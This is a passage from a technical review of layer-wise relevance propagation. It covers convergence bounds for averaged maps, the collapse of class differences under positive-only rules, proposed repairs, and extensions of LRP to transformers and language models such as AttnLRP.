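To keep the error below $t$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to use

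$$m = \frac{r^2}{2t^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

copies. The error shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ for every method with bounded scores, so the methods differ only in the range $r$.

Binder and colleagues derive $r$ for a network with $n$ layers, starting the backward pass with a total relevance of 1:

| Method | Range $r$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient of a ReLU network | $2\,\lVert W_1\rVert \cdots \lVert W_n\rVert$ |
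| z+ rule | 1 |
| LRP-αβ with β > 0 | $2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1}$ |
| LRP-γ, under a condition on γ | $2^{n-1}\, b^{\,n-1}\left(\frac{1+\gamma}{1+\gamma-\sqrt\gamma} + \frac{1}{\sqrt\gamma-1}\right)$ |

Here $\lVert W_l\rVert$ is the norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For γ of at least 4, $b = (1+\gamma)/(1+\gamma-\sqrt\gamma)$. The main result is that the range for LRP-αβ does not depend on the weights, while the range for the gradient grows with them.

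For the z+ rule this is easy to see, since the scores are non-negative and sum to 1. For β > 0, the proof tracks the total positive relevance $P$ and the total negative relevance $N$, the latter taken without its sign. One layer down, they are at most

$$P' \le (1+\beta)P + \beta N, \qquad N' \le \beta P + (1+\beta)N .$$

The weights affect how a neuron divides its relevance among its inputs, but the rule fixes how much positive and negative relevance the neuron sends out in total.

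LRP-γ needs a condition because its denominator can still come close to zero. Binder and colleagues require γ > 1 and, for every neuron that has positive contributions,

$$\sum |\text{negative contributions}| \;<\; \sqrt\gamma\,\sum \text{positive contributions}.$$

With γ = 100, the negative contributions must be less than ten times as large as the positive ones, although the denominator would not reach zero until they were 101 times as large. An active ReLU neuron without a bias always meets this condition, because its positive contributions must outweigh the negative ones for it to be active. The condition matters for neurons with biases, and for transformers, where many layers have no ReLU after them. The result does not cover the default of γ = 0.25 in the Julia-XAI documentation.

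### How many copies the bounds require

For the z+ rule, an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 185 copies. An error of 0.1 is large, however, because the total relevance of 1 is spread over the whole image. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so the average score is about 0.00002, and an error of 0.1 is 5,000 times as large. Guaranteeing an error no larger than the average score takes about 4.6 billion copies. The figure of 185 also applies to only one pixel at a time, and a simple guarantee for all pixels at once takes 726 copies.

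The other ranges are even less useful. With β = 1 and 16 layers, the range is $3 \cdot 2^{30}$, or more than three billion, and an error of 0.1 would require about $2 \times 10^{21}$ copies. The range is this large partly because the proof rounds up. Adding the two inequalities above shows that $P + N$ grows by a factor of at most $1 + 2\beta$ per layer, which gives a range of $3^{16}$, or about 43 million, which is 75 times smaller but still too large to be of practical use.

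The bound for LRP-γ is also loose. As γ goes to infinity, LRP-γ becomes the z+ rule, whose range is 1, but the bound on the range for 16 layers approaches 32,768. At γ = 1,000, this bound is about 56,000.

The bounds don't always favour LRP. If each of the 16 weight matrices has a norm of 3, the gradient's range is about 86 million, far below the three billion for β = 1. Comparing upper bounds also doesn't show which average converges faster, because either bound may be far above the actual range.

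Real averages need far fewer copies than the bound from Hoeffding's inequality, because the error depends on how much a score varies, while the bound uses only the interval in which the score must lie. If a pixel's score typically varies by half its mean from copy to copy, an average over 100 copies has a typical error of 5% of the mean. How much the scores vary has to be measured in experiments.

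### Measurements on three networks

Binder and colleagues ran such experiments on ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S (a newer convolutional network) and Swin-V2-Tiny (a vision transformer), using the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images. They altered each image either by adding Gaussian noise with variance 1 or by randomly changing its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. For $m$ = 25, 50 and 100, they averaged the maps from two separate sets of $m$ altered copies and measured the distance between the two averages. If the averages are $d$ apart, at least one of them is $d/2$ or more from the expected map.

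They compared LRP with the squared gradient and with gradient × input. Without rescaling, the median distance was larger for the gradient methods in every comparison, by factors from about 52 to 78,000. In most comparisons, the p-value was about $1.67 \times 10^{-165}$, the smallest their test can give for 1,000 images. The gradient method must therefore have been less stable on every image in those comparisons.

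Most of this difference is only a matter of scale. If someone multiplied the last layer's weights by 10, the distances between gradient maps would also grow tenfold, although the maps would look the same on a screen. Binder and colleagues saw this problem and repeated the comparison after rescaling every average to length 1. The table shows how many times larger the median distance was for gradient × input than for LRP, with Gaussian noise and $m$ = 100:

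| Network | z+ rule, before / after rescaling | LRP-αβ with β = 1, before / after | LRP-γ with γ = 1,000, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 338 / 8.0 | 52 / 3.4 | 297 / 7.5 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 1,478 / 8.7 | 450 / 3.3 | 1,366 / 8.7 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 11,508 / 8.0 | 1,573 / 3.5 | 727 / 0.6 |

A factor of 8 is still a real advantage, because the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ and gradient × input would need roughly 64 times as many copies to become equally stable. The advantage of the z+ rule fell to a factor of about 2 to 3 when the copies differed in colour instead of noise. For β = 1, the advantage sometimes disappeared. On ResNet-50, the factor relative to the squared gradient was between 0.9 and 1.3.

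The comparison also isn't entirely fair after rescaling to length 1, because two maps without negative scores can be close just because they spread their relevance over many of the same pixels. The earlier two-pixel maps (1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1) are only 0.18 apart after rescaling, while two unrelated maps with scores of both signs are typically about 1.41 apart. Part of the z+ rule's advantage may therefore come from the lack of negative scores. Subtracting the mean from each map before rescaling would show how large this part is.

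LRP-γ did worse on the transformer, Swin-V2-Tiny, where the gradient methods were more stable in every comparison after rescaling, with factors between 0.2 and 0.8. Binder and colleagues did not check whether their condition on γ held in the experiments. Small denominators are a plausible cause, since a transformer has many neurons that can break the condition.

The results for γ = 100 on ResNet-50 also suggest occasional very large scores. With 25 noisy copies, the paired test favoured LRP-γ. With 100, it gave a p-value of 1.0, which is possible only if LRP-γ was less stable than the squared gradient on at least 290 or so of the 1,000 images, even though the median distance after rescaling was 2.1 times as large for the squared gradient. If a few copies produce extreme scores, a larger sample is more likely to include one, much as in the $1/s$ example. Binder and colleagues also noticed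 these outliers and concluded that γ = 100 is often too small.

Raising γ reduces the outliers but brings the rule closer to the z+ rule. At γ = 1,000, the neuron with weights (1, −1) and input (2, 1) gives its second input a relevance of only −0.0005. The settings that stabilize averages are therefore also the most prone to rank-1 convergence. But a low γ causes problems besides unstable averages. Binder and colleagues show in the supplement to the version they presented in 2026 that maps do worse in an occlusion test if γ is too low or β too high.

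### Robustness or loss of information

Binder and colleagues regard independence from the weight norms as a form of robustness. They compare LRP-αβ to gradient clipping, which limits the size of gradients so that a few extreme values can't disrupt training. They also write that their result explains why LRP maps change so little when the upper layers are randomized. Critics such as Sixt and colleagues see this as a loss of information about the model.

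Some independence from the weights is desirable. Doubling every weight in the last layer doubles the logits, but the network still ranks the classes in the same order for the same reasons. A map that stays the same has therefore lost no important information. The gradient map changes only in scale.

Randomization, however, changes much more than the size of the weights, and the bounds don't explain why a map should change little in response. A range of 1 means only that each score lies between 0 and 1. A method that put all the relevance on a single pixel, chosen using the upper weights, would have the same range as the z+ rule, but randomizing the upper layers could move all the relevance to a different pixel. Rank-1 convergence is the better explanation because it concerns the shape of the map. The comparison with gradient clipping has a similar weakness. Clipping a gradient to a maximum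 length keeps its direction, whereas the z+ rule changes the direction and can make the maps for two classes nearly identical.

Fast statistical convergence saves computing time for someone who has already chosen a method, but Binder and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it makes one method better overall. A user who wants to know why the network preferred one class to another needs the error of the average to be small relative to the difference between the two classes' maps. Under the z+ rule, both the error and the difference can be tiny. The experiments measured only the error, so they don't show whether averaging makes the difference easier to see.

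## Repaired rules for image networks

Averaging makes a z+ map more stable, but it can't restore a difference between classes that the backward pass has already removed. Sixt and colleagues suggest letting negative relevance flow back, as DeepLIFT does. Most proposed repairs either do this in some layers or subtract one map from another. PatternAttribution uses the training data instead, but its maps also lost the difference between classes.

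### Signed rules in the dense layers

Composite LRP uses different propagation rules in different parts of the network. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) recommended such a combination in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes it as LRP-0 in the dense layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers, while *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a mixture of LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ.

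LRP-0 keeps the negative contributions in the dense layers, so the relevance that reaches the convolutions still depends on the class. Sixt and colleagues tested LRP-0 in the dense layers of VGG-16 together with LRP-αβ in the convolutions, using α = 1 and α = 2. The maps changed when they randomized the upper layers, which is an improvement on the plain z+ rule. But the changes mostly made whole areas of the image stronger or weaker, and the detail within each area stayed the same. This happened because random relevance vectors, compared by cosine similarity, stayed apart in the dense layers but began to align as soon as LRP-αβ was applied.

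The earlier example with two image positions shows what survives. The matrix $A$ acts separately at each position and, after many layers, divides the relevance there in the ratio 4 to 3. Suppose that the dense layers give the left position a total of 3 and the right one −1 for "cat", and the reverse for "dog". The maps are then

$$\text{cat: } (1.71,\, 1.29,\, -0.57,\, -0.43), \qquad \text{dog: } (-0.57,\, -0.43,\, 1.71,\, 1.29).$$

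The maps clearly differ, and they correctly show which side of the image contains evidence for which animal. But the ratio within each position is still 4 to 3 for every class. In VGG-16, the dense layers receive a grid of 7 × 7 positions, so they control only the total relevance at each of about 49 positions in an image of 50,176 pixels. The map can show that the network found evidence for "cat" in the upper left, but not whether that evidence was the ear or the collar.

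Evidence for and against a class can also cancel within one position. If LRP-0 assigns relevances of 5 and −5 to two channels at the same position, they sum to zero and only the shrinking part of the formula remains. After five layers, the relevances are 0.012 and −0.012, so the position looks blank next to the others, although the dense layers depended heavily on both channels.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* also describes a variant with a flat rule in the lowest layers, which divides a neuron's relevance evenly among all its inputs. Neurons that apply different filters to the same patch then pass down the same pattern. In the first layer, this removes any remaining information about which filter mattered, but the amount of relevance can still differ from patch to patch.

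### Why the collapse remains global in ResNet-50

Composite LRP did not help on ResNet-50, where changing the class being explained could not even rescale separate areas of the relevance map. According to Sixt and colleagues, one reason is that ResNet-50 averages each channel over all 49 positions before its only dense layer, so every position receives the same gradient vector. The other is that the last convolutions mix the positions of their small grid within a few layers.

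Even with the averaging, relevance can differ between positions, because LRP-0 multiplies the gradient by the activations. Suppose there are two channels, with "cat" depending only on the first and "dog" only on the second. If the activations are (2, 1) at the left position and (4, 2) at the right, the relevance for both classes splits between left and right in the ratio 1 to 2. If the right position has (1, 2) instead, the ratio is 2 to 1 for "cat" and 1 to 2 for "dog". The choice of class therefore affects how relevance is split between positions only if the channels are active in different proportions at those positions. In VGG-16, the first dense layer has separate weights for every position, so it can treat left and right differently even when the proportions are the same.

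Any differences between positions that remain after the averaging then pass through the convolutions, whose filters spread relevance to neighbouring positions. In ResNet-50, only one layer uses a signed rule, and relevance then passes through about 50 convolutions on its way back to the input, so little slows the collapse.

### Larger values of α and β

Larger values of α and β can also let the convolutions keep more negative relevance. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on the older network CaffeNet, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Sixt and colleagues found that α = 2 and β = 1 still collapses. In their simulations, products of random matrices converged when β was below 4, so they added α = 5 and β = 4 to their tests. This setting collapsed less on VGG-16 but still collapsed considerably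 on ResNet-50.

The estimate for wide layers with random weights agrees with this order. For LRP-αβ, the relative spread of the matrix entries is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\pi(\alpha^2 + \beta^2) - 1},$$

which is 3.8 for α = 2 and 11.3 for α = 5. In a convolution with 3 × 3 filters and 512 channels, a lower neuron receives relevance from up to 4,608 upper ones. If a tenth of these are active, each layer keeps a fraction of about $\rho/\sqrt{461}$ of the difference between two relevance vectors. After three layers, α = 2 leaves about 0.6% of it and α = 5 about 15%. Trained weights are not random, so the figures are only a guide, but they suggest that even 5 and 4 delay the collapse rather than prevent it. ResNet-50 has about three times as many layers as VGG-16, which gives the collapse more time.

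LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4 has the drawback of producing maps that Sixt and colleagues describe as rather noisy. The rule gives negative contributions a fixed share of the relevance even if they are tiny, and with these values the share is four times the neuron's own relevance. The total of the absolute scores can grow ninefold in every layer, and the map then consists of large scores of opposite sign that nearly cancel.

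### A γ that falls from layer to layer

LRP-γ avoids some of this noise because it gives weak negative contributions little relevance. Let $P$ be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and $N$ the sum of its negative ones without their sign. LRP-γ is then the same as LRP-αβ with a separate β for each neuron:

$$\beta_k = \frac{N}{(1+\gamma)P - N}, \qquad \alpha_k = 1 + \beta_k .$$

An active neuron without a bias has $N < P$, so its β is below $1/\gamma$. For γ = 0.25 the limit is 4, which a neuron approaches only if its positive and negative contributions almost cancel. If the negative contributions are half as large as the positive ones, β is 0.67. The setting α = 5 and β = 4 is therefore an extreme case of γ = 0.25. Even that setting collapsed considerably on ResNet-50, so there is little reason to expect γ = 0.25 to prevent the collapse there.

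Some users choose a smaller γ for layers closer to the output, so that the upper layers keep more negative relevance and the lower ones produce cleaner maps. For VGG-16, *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) sets γ to 0.5 in the third convolutional block, halves it in each later block, and sets it to 0 in the dense layers. The upper limits on β are then 2, 4 and 8 for the three blocks. This is a version of composite LRP with a gradual transition instead of a sudden one.

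Little is known about how well the schedule preserves class differences. The VGG-16 experiment follows relevance along paths through the network for two images, a teapot and a dumbbell, and explains only the predicted class of each. The paths mark edges of the teapot in the third block and the centres of its parts in the fourth. They would look just as good if the paths for another class were the same. Running the class test on this schedule and measuring each block separately would show where the differences disappear.

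### Subtracting the map of an opposing class

A contrastive method accepts that two maps are nearly the same and looks at what is left after subtracting them. Gu and colleagues use the z+ rule to compute a map $R$ for the target class and a map $R_{\text{dual}}$ for its opposite, such as "not a zebra". Their contrastive LRP then keeps only the positive differences:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}}) .$$

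Two versions of the method model the opposite of the target class differently. One spreads the target's score evenly over all the other classes and propagates it back from there. The other starts from the target class but reverses the signs of its weights in the last layer.

Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation, an earlier method, makes the same change inside the last layer. Excitation Backpropagation uses the z+ rule, and its contrastive version replaces the last propagation matrix $Z^+$ by $Z^+ - N^+$, where $N^+$ is the z+ matrix for the reversed weights. If $C$ is the product of all the lower matrices and $v_c$ selects the class, then

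$$C\,(Z^+ - N^+)\,v_c = C Z^+ v_c - C N^+ v_c .$$

The result is therefore the difference of two z+ maps, as in Gu and colleagues' version with reversed weights. The subtraction introduces negative numbers only in the top layer. The layers below still contribute the product $C$, which collapses as before. Sixt and colleagues point out that with more dense layers, the contrastive maps would again become insensitive to the class over the whole image.

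### How a small difference fills the picture

Suppose that every layer has three neurons and the propagation matrix

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.4 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

and that the classes A, B and C start with all their relevance at the first, second and third neuron. After five layers, the maps are almost uniform:

| Class or difference | Scores of the three features | Positive part after rescaling |
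|---|---|---|
| A | (0.349, 0.333, 0.318) | – |
| B | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | – |
| C | (0.318, 0.333, 0.349) | – |
| A minus B | (0.016, 0.000, −0.016) | (1, 0, 0) |
| B minus C | (0.016, 0.000, −0.016) | (1, 0, 0) |

The maps for A and B differ by less than 2% of the total relevance at any feature. Rescaling the difference for display gives the first feature full brightness and makes the others black, so the network appears to have based its choice entirely on that feature.

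The last two rows show that contrastive maps can also collapse. "A rather than B" and "B rather than C" produce the same picture, although they start from different neurons. In each layer, the matrix halves differences along (1, 0, −1) and shrinks differences along (1, −2, 1) to a tenth, so after five layers only the first direction is still noticeable. Subtraction removes the direction that all maps share, and the next most persistent direction then dominates. If a network had collapsed to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, the difference would consist of rounding errors.

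Sixt and colleagues divide each map by its sum in their formula for contrastive LRP, whereas Gu and colleagues say they avoid normalization. The choice matters little because both maps start with the same total relevance, so dividing by it changes only the scale. Displaying the difference between the maps as a picture is the step that enlarges its values.

A small difference can still be informative, and some evidence suggests that it is on VGG-16. For photographs with a zebra and an elephant, Gu and colleagues got almost the same z+ map for both classes, while contrastive LRP marked the right animal for each, even in mixed herds. We would expect this if relevance collapses quickly within each image position but slowly between distant ones, because the two animals stand in different places.

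They also explained eight neurons in the first dense layer for a photograph of a toyshop. The z+ maps were again nearly identical, while the contrastive maps marked a lion for one neuron, a gorilla for another and a monkey for a third. When they covered the patch that scored highest for a neuron, that neuron's activation was often the one that dropped most. The differences between the contrastive maps therefore contained real information about the neurons, and this test is better evidence of that than how plausible the maps look.

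Gu and colleagues' larger tests are less informative about class sensitivity. On 50,000 ImageNet images, they covered a 9 × 9 pixel patch around the highest score and measured how far the output for the correct class fell. On VGG-16, the average fall was 0.371 for the z+ maps and 0.384 and 0.391 for the two contrastive versions. It was 0.448 for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on the last layer, so a large fall is not evidence of class sensitivity. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that similar classes still get similar contrastive maps.

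*EVO-LRP* (2025) tunes LRP's parameters by an evolutionary search and then subtracts a map for all classes from the map for one class. It also adds up maps tuned for different goals and clips the most extreme 1% of scores at each end. The combined maps look sharper than those of LRP-0 and Grad-CAM. But clipping also makes weak differences more visible, so a sharp map doesn't show how much relevance the classes share.

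### Did the active neurons cause the problem?

Gu and colleagues attributed class insensitivity to both the pattern of active neurons (the ReLU masks) and the pooling switches, which record the position of the largest input in each max-pooling window.

Sixt and colleagues reject this diagnosis. They describe it as a problem of missing masks and switches, but Gu and colleagues blame the ones that are present. LRP-0 is a counterexample because its maps change with the class even though the masks are shared. Conversely, a product of non-negative matrices collapses even if every neuron is active and there is no pooling. The masks determine where relevance can be nonzero but not how much each neuron gets. For example, the maps (5, 1) and (1, 5) are nonzero at the same two pixels but rank them in opposite order.

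The choice of repair also depends on the cause. If the masks were responsible, no rule that respects them could separate the classes, and subtraction would be the natural remedy. If the cause is the lack of negative numbers, the rule has to change.

### A rule without denominators

The 2025 rule by Nyiri and Gibaru, which avoids small denominators by dividing by the number of inputs, does keep negative numbers in every layer. In a dense network, writing out the recursion gives, up to a constant factor,

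$$R = x \odot \big(W_1^\top D_1\, W_2^\top D_2 \cdots W_n^\top v_c\big)\, f_c(x),$$

where $D_l$ contains the activations of layer $l$. The formula is gradient × input with each ReLU's factor of 0 or 1 replaced by the neuron's activation. The weights keep their signs, so the proof of collapse for the z+ rule does not apply.

But the activations disturb the cancellation between paths. In the two-pixel network with the output $h_1 - h_2 = x_1$ and the input (2, 1), the hidden activations are 3 and 1. The rule assigns a quarter of the relevance to the second pixel, which has no influence on the output. LRP-0 assigns that pixel nothing, and the z+ rule assigns it a third. In deep networks the activations multiply along each path, so a few strongly active paths may dominate the map for every class. Nyiri and Gibaru compare their rule with others on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 by displaying the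 highest-scoring pixels, which can reveal noise but not whether the upper layers affect the map.

### Relevance propagation as optimal transport

In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (November 2026), the same researchers, Gibaru and Nyiri, treat relevance as a flow through the network and require each hidden neuron to pass on exactly what it receives. Among all such flows, they choose the one closest, in relative entropy, to a reference flow taken from the forward pass. If the reference consists of the positive contributions, the solution is the z+ rule. Signed contributions give LRP-0, and weighting the two signs separately gives LRP-αβ.

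This puts the older rules in a common framework, but it gives the user no basis for choosing among them. The closest flow always has a distance of zero, because it divides each neuron's relevance in the proportions of the reference. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem neither selects a reference nor guarantees a faithful map. The choice of reference is therefore as open as the choice of root point in Deep Taylor Decomposition.

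LRPN, one of two new kinds of rule, lets α and β differ between neurons and corrects the conservation error that occurs in LRP-αβ when a neuron's contributions all have the same sign. In one version, α is the neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, and the inputs with negative contributions receive the remaining share as positive relevance. With α = 0.75, a neuron with contributions 2 and −1 gives its inputs 0.75 and 0.25 of its relevance, so the second input counts as evidence for the output even though it lowers it. The matrix entries are all non-negative and every column sums to 1, the same conditions under which the z+ rule collapses.

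Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation compares the whole relevance flow with the reference at every connection, instead of only comparing how each neuron divides its relevance. Solving for this flow requires repeated passes through the network. In a small example, one input feeds two hidden neurons equally, and these contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. The z+ rule sends 4 units of relevance through the first neuron and 1 through the second. The Sinkhorn rule also accounts for the equal connections from the input, so it sends 3.33 and 1.67.

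This method could in principle escape the collapse, because its propagation matrices in the lower layers depend on the whole network, including the explained class. But its scores can also differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, multiplying the first hidden neuron by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 leaves the function unchanged but raises the amount that flows through this neuron from 3.33 to 4.29.

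Gibaru and Nyiri tested the rules on VGG-16. The occlusion score in the table comes from blurring patches in order of relevance, and a higher score is better. They measured localization as the share of absolute relevance that falls on the animal in photographs of cats and dogs. For class sensitivity, they took 50 other photographs and compared the maps for the two classes the network ranked highest, using the rank correlation of the absolute scores:

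| Rule | Occlusion score | Share on the animal | Correlation between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 |
| z+ rule | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| LRPN with α = 2, β = 1 | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| LRPN with α set by activation | 0.419 | 0.785 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn, positive contributions | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn, with negative contributions | 0.427 | 0.820 | 1.00 |
| Random map | −0.001 | 0.577 | – |

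Every rule except LRP-0 ranks the pixels almost identically for both classes, so the new rules do not solve the problem. Some correlation is expected because the two highest-ranked classes are often similar and taking absolute values hides changes of sign, but LRP-0's correlation was only 0.76 under the same conditions. The Sinkhorn rule depends on the whole network, but this evidently made no practical difference here. It took 22 seconds per image, or 93 with negative contributions, compared with 0.16 for the z+ rule.

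The table also shows why users hesitate to switch to LRP-0. Its occlusion score is barely better than a random map's, partly because positive and negative relevance cancel within each patch. LRP-0 is also less stable than the z+ rule. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the LRP-0 maps by 1.5% and the z+ maps by 0.06%.

This disadvantage may be smaller on newer networks. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network from 2022 whose hidden activations can be negative, LRP-0 had an occlusion score of 0.216, the same as the z+ rule with the conservation repair. Without the repair, the z+ rule lost a median of 45% of the output because some neurons had no positive contributions to receive the relevance. LRPN with α = 2 and β = 1 increased the sum of the absolute scores to 21 times the output. The version with α set by activation had the best occlusion score, 0.249. LRP-0 no longer equals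 gradient × input on this network, and gradient × input scored only 0.063, so how a rule handles the nonlinearities can matter as much as whether it keeps the signs.

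## Relevance propagation in transformers and language models

The relevance propagation rules for image networks assume that a neuron adds up weighted inputs and then applies a simple nonlinearity. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also multiply activations by each other and divide by them. These steps need extra rules, and the choice of rules affects both the stability of the scores and the risk of collapse.

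### What a transformer computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a vector. An attention head computes three further vectors for each token, called its query $q$, key $k$ and value $v$. The output for token $j$ is a weighted average of the values:

$$o_j = \sum_i A_{ji} v_i, \qquad A_{ji} = \frac{e^{z_{ji}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{jk}}}, \qquad z_{ji} = \frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt d},$$

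where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The second formula is the softmax, which turns the scores $z$ into positive weights that sum to 1. After attention, each token's vector passes separately through a few dense layers.

Skip connections need no new rule because, as in a ResNet, relevance can be split between the shortcut and the block in proportion to what each contributes. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, a common variant, rescales the vector without subtracting the mean.

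### How normalization destroys relevance

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) showed that gradient × input fails badly at normalization. Doubling a vector before normalization doesn't change the result, so the gradient along the vector is zero and the scores add up to zero. For example, suppose a layer divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, and the output is the sum of the results, 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Gradient × input gives the two inputs scores of 0.096 and −0.096, which cancel even though the output is 1.4.

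Real layers add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance, so a fraction $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$ of the relevance remains. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, that is about one millionth. Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the divisor as a constant. In the example, the scores become (0.6, 0.8) and add up to the output again.

### Holding the attention weights constant

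Attention has the opposite problem, because it can create relevance. For example, if a head attends to two tokens with values 2 and 1 and scores 1.39 and 0, the attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the output is 1.8. Gradient × input assigns relevance of 1.6 and 0.2 to the two values, which already accounts for the whole output. It also assigns 0.22 to the query and 0.22 to the keys, for a total of 2.24. Ali and colleagues proved that the excess depends on the covariance between the scores and the token vectors, which is unlikely to be zero because the scores are computed from those vectors.

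They therefore treat the attention weights as constants too. The average becomes an ordinary linear layer, and relevance divides in proportion to the contributions:

$$R(v_i) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} v_i}{\sum_k A_{jk} v_k}\, R(o_j) .$$

In the example, the values receive relevance of 1.6 and 0.2, and the query and keys receive none. Later papers call this method CP-LRP. A programmer can implement it by blocking the gradient through the attention weights and the normalizing divisors, then computing gradient × input. The result explains a network with a frozen attention pattern, so it can show which values contributed under those attention weights, but not why the head produced those weights.

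Ali and colleagues tested the rules by starting with a blank sentence and restoring its words in order of relevance. A good ranking should quickly raise the probability of the correct class. For short film reviews, the area under the probability curve was 0.847 for gradient × input, 0.855 with the attention rule alone, 0.907 with the normalization rule alone and 0.908 with both, so the normalization rule brought nearly all of the improvement. On longer reviews, the attention rule alone made the result slightly worse.

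### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted relevance to reach the queries and keys as well. Their method handles an attention head in four steps:

1. It divides the relevance of the output among the products $A_{ji}v_i$ in proportion to their size. In the example, the products receive 1.6 and 0.2.
2. It splits each product's relevance equally between the two factors. The values receive 0.8 and 0.1, and so do the attention weights. Applying LRP-ε to each factor without this halving would double the total.
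3. It passes the relevance of the weights through the softmax with the rule below.
4. It splits the relevance of each score equally between the query and the key.

The softmax rule is

$$R(z_i) = z_i\Big(R(A_i) - A_i \sum_k R(A_k)\Big),$$

which amounts to gradient × input for this one operation. The first score receives 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.11, and the second receives 0 because it is itself zero. Of the original 1.8, only about 1.01 is passed on. Achtibat and colleagues assign the rest to a hidden bias, on the grounds that a softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero.

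This rule inherits two weaknesses of gradient × input. If a head puts all its weight on one token, the softmax is saturated and the scores receive no relevance, although they determined which token the head attended to. The rule also depends on an arbitrary offset in the scores. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the relevances from (0.11, 0) to (0.19, −0.08).

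Achtibat and colleagues derive their rules from Deep Taylor Decomposition, but they expand the softmax around the actual input and the normalization around zero. They reject expanding the normalization around the actual input because that would send almost all the relevance to the bias. This is a sensible engineering choice, but it again shows how little the theory determines.

### Relevances of a quadrillion

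Some earlier versions of LRP for transformers passed the relevance of each attention weight unchanged to its score. In the example, the second score would receive a relevance of 0.1 even though its value is 0. The next step divides by that value, so the relevance explodes. Spreading the softmax's bias evenly over the scores has the same effect.

Achtibat and colleagues compared these methods on the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, using a question about a passage on Mount Everest. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4. With the two older treatments of the softmax, the relevances reached magnitudes of about $10^{15}$, and the maps looked like random noise.

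Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that even the stable rules ignore the positional encoding, the part of the model that represents word order, and that this also violates conservation.

### Which change improved the results?

Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens or pixels from the input, once in order of decreasing relevance and once in order of increasing relevance. The score is the area between the two output curves, so higher is better:

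| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

For the language model, AttnLRP was clearly better than CP-LRP. For the vision transformer, both of the best methods use LRP-γ in the dense and convolutional layers. Switching to LRP-γ accounts for nearly all of the gain, and the new attention rules added only 0.13. LRP-γ approaches the z+ rule for large γ, so the setting that helped most is also the one most open to collapse. A removal test might not reveal this collapse, because it tracks the output for one class.

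Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, used grammar as a ground truth. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" has to choose between "is" and "are", and the evidence should lie on the subject, "keys". They explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms for about 29,000 natural sentences. The table gives the share of correctly predicted cases in which one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject:

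| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit follows the skip connections and adds up what each attention block contributes to the logit, without tracing relevance back through the dense layers. It performed best on GPT-2, while AttnLRP performed best on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, so a method's good result on one family of models is weak evidence that it will work well on another.

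They also proved that AttnLRP, like CP-LRP, is gradient × input on a modified network. For instance, to split a product equally, the software computes half of it normally and blocks the gradient through the other half. This halves the gradient without changing the output. Plain gradient × input does poorly in the table, so these small modifications matter a great deal.

### Leaving out one word at a time

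*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP with the effect of removing each token individually. On BERT, the average correlation with this effect was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP on short film reviews, but 0.26 and 0.25 on longer reviews. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers, so You et al. consider the softmax rule a major source of error.

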